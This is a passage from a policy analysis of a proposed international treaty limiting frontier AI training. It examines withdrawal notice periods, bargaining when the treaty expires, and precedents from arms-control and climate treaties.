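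The model for this is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members promised research and left specific limits to a later agreement, the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order by imposing the limit first, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning. This weakens the precedent, because members of a training regime would have to agree on when to end restraint, with companies waiting to resume, while the ozone negotiators had to agree on when to start it. None of the treaties Finke surveys includes a condition for ending it once its purpose is achieved.

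### Where the four months come from

Finke bases the notice period on a hypothetical emergency. A state outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre. Finke wants members to be free to respond before that state can overtake them. Finke assumes that the limit is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. According to Epoch AI data that Finke consulted in April 2026, the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre would take twelve months, but one frontier facility had already been completed in about four. Finke uses the shorter time, so that a member giving notice when construction began would be free to train when the building was ready.

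This assumes that members notice the construction immediately. If they take two months, a member that then gives notice is bound until the end of month six, but a new data centre equivalent to 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP by the end of month five. To free members by month four, the notice period would have to equal the construction time minus the detection lag, here two months. The outsider would probably have worse algorithms, so members could tolerate some delay, but less than Finke's calculation suggests.

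Four months also makes sense only if the limit is high. Under the much lower limit in MIRI's draft treaty, a far smaller site could finish a forbidden run within days. Finke acknowledges that these sites might take less time to build, and an outsider might already own one.

Members also need protection from one another, which is a more serious problem. Finke expects companies to keep offering existing AI systems during the agreement, so American and Chinese companies would still have large data centres. A departing member could switch these to training as soon as its notice ended, without building anything. Here a longer notice period is better, because it gives the other members more time to check what the departing member is doing and try to persuade it to stay. Finke notes that four months would be shorter than about 70 percent of the notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

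A single notice period cannot work well for both emergencies and other withdrawals. A regime could let members leave within two months if inspectors confirmed that an outsider was about to exceed the limit, and require a year's notice for any other reason. It could also suspend the limit for everyone in such an emergency, so that no member had to leave. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider could realistically build frontier AI. That would protect the limit better in theory, but a risk-tolerant state might then refuse to sign.

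### Who has the stronger hand at expiry

Finke assumes that the members consider AI about as dangerous as governments considered nuclear war in the 1960s, and that they expect similar economic benefits. If their tolerances differ, the outcome may depend on what happens when they fail to agree. Suppose that after five years a cautious and a risk-tolerant member value the possible outcomes like this:

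| Outcome | Cautious member | Risk-tolerant member |
|---|---|---|
| The old limit continues | 10 | 5 |
| They agree on a looser limit | 6 | 8 |
| No agreement, and both race | 0 | 4 |

If the agreement continues unless both members change it, the cautious member can refuse to loosen the limit and get 10. The risk-tolerant member stays because it would get 4 by leaving instead of 5.

If the agreement expires unless both members renew it, the risk-tolerant member is in the stronger position. It can demand the looser limit and threaten to let the agreement end, which would lose it only 1 compared with keeping the old limit. The cautious member would lose 6 by refusing the looser limit, so it will probably give in. Under Finke's plan, which works this way, the limit may disappear altogether if cautious members reject relaxation conditions they consider too lax. Requiring every member to accept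 those conditions may therefore protect the cautious ones less than it seems to.

A favourable default helps the cautious member less when the other member can leave. If racing became worth 6 to the risk-tolerant member, perhaps because it had moved ahead, that member would leave rather than keep the old limit. The cautious member would then prefer to loosen the limit, whichever default the treaty used. The default therefore matters most while the risk-tolerant member still prefers the old limit to a race.

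Continuation may deter a risk-tolerant state from joining if it expects to be outvoted or blocked later. One compromise would be to make Finke's two-year extension automatic. The risk-tolerant member would then gain nothing for two years by refusing to negotiate, and the cautious member could not keep the limit forever just by rejecting every proposal.

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, is another model. It required a majority of its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. They could not choose to let it lapse, so no state could threaten the others with that outcome. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The United States and China would probably not let a majority of other states decide such a question about AI, but they might agree to rule out expiry as an option.

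### How five treaties ended or lost members

Earlier treaties provide some evidence about how exit clauses work when governments use them.

| Treaty | Duration and exit clause | Notice | Who used it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | In force at least until the end of 1936; no reason needed | 2 years | Japan, in December 1934 | The treaty ended for everyone, and a naval race followed |
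| NPT, 1968 | 25 years, then indefinite; a state must cite extraordinary events | 3 months | North Korea, in 1993 (suspended) and 2003 | North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Indefinite; a state must cite extraordinary events | 6 months | The United States, in December 2001 | The treaty ended in June 2002, and Russia abandoned another arms treaty, START II |
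| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus an extension of up to 5; a state must cite extraordinary events | 3 months | Nobody, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 | The treaty expired in February 2026 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | No exit for 3 years; no reason needed | 1 year | The United States, in 2019 and 2025 | No other member left; the United States rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026 |

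The Washington Naval Treaty limited the number and size of warships and allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five that the United States or Britain had. The powers signed it in February 1922, as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) records, and Japan gave notice less than thirteen years later, although Finke's appendix puts the notice at the end of a 24-year period. Japan's ambassador, Saito, explained in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* that Japan wanted to end the ratios.

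US Secretary of State Hull (1934) replied mildly in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, expressing regret but accepting that any nation has the right not to renew a treaty. An American official wrote in a State Department telegram that Japan was doing "something she has a legal right to do", whereas it had violated the Nine-Power Treaty, a separate agreement about China. The clause therefore gave everyone two years' warning without an immediate crisis, but it did not prevent the race. Japan used the time to design the battleship *Yamato*, almost twice the size the treaty allowed, and began building it in 1937.

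Finke cites the relative success of this treaty as a reason to omit a withdrawal clause. The treaty restrained battleship building for over a decade, during which no member could lawfully leave. But it also shows that a dissatisfied member might leave as soon as the terms allow.

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted defences against nuclear missiles, because of threats from outside the agreement. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered protection against terrorists and "rogue-state" missiles. Finke's withdrawal clause is meant for a similar situation. But each state decides for itself which events are extraordinary. A risk-tolerant government that already wanted to race might treat a minor advance by an outsider as reason enough to leave.

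North Korea's case shows that a notice period can give diplomacy time to work. Article X of the NPT requires three months' notice of withdrawal (Finke gives six). North Korea gave notice in March 1993, then suspended it in June after talks with the United States, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. When it announced its withdrawal again in January 2003, it claimed that it had only that one day left to wait. Many governments still do not recognise the withdrawal. A training regime could avoid this dispute by requiring a member that suspends its notice to serve the full period again if it later decides to leave.

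In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, but said it would stay within the limits. It did not use the treaty's exit clause. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. A government could likewise suspend its participation in a training agreement while claiming to respect the limit, and its rivals would have much more trouble checking that claim, since missile silos are easier to count from space than computing operations. The regime could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as notice of withdrawal, so that other members could start preparing immediately.

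President Trump announced the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on climate change in June 2017, but the agreement barred any exit for its first three years and then required a year's notice (Huikuri 2023). The United States could not leave until November 2020, the day after Trump lost the election, and his successor rejoined within months. When Trump returned to office in 2025, the three-year bar no longer applied, and the second withdrawal took one year. A minimum stay like this can outlast a government that accepts more risk than its predecessor did, but it works only once unless the bar restarts when a state rejoins.

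Some obligations can also continue after a state has left. Huikuri notes that the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a withdrawal. A training regime could require a former member to admit inspectors for another year. A government leaving in order to race might refuse, but the other members would then know they had little time to respond.
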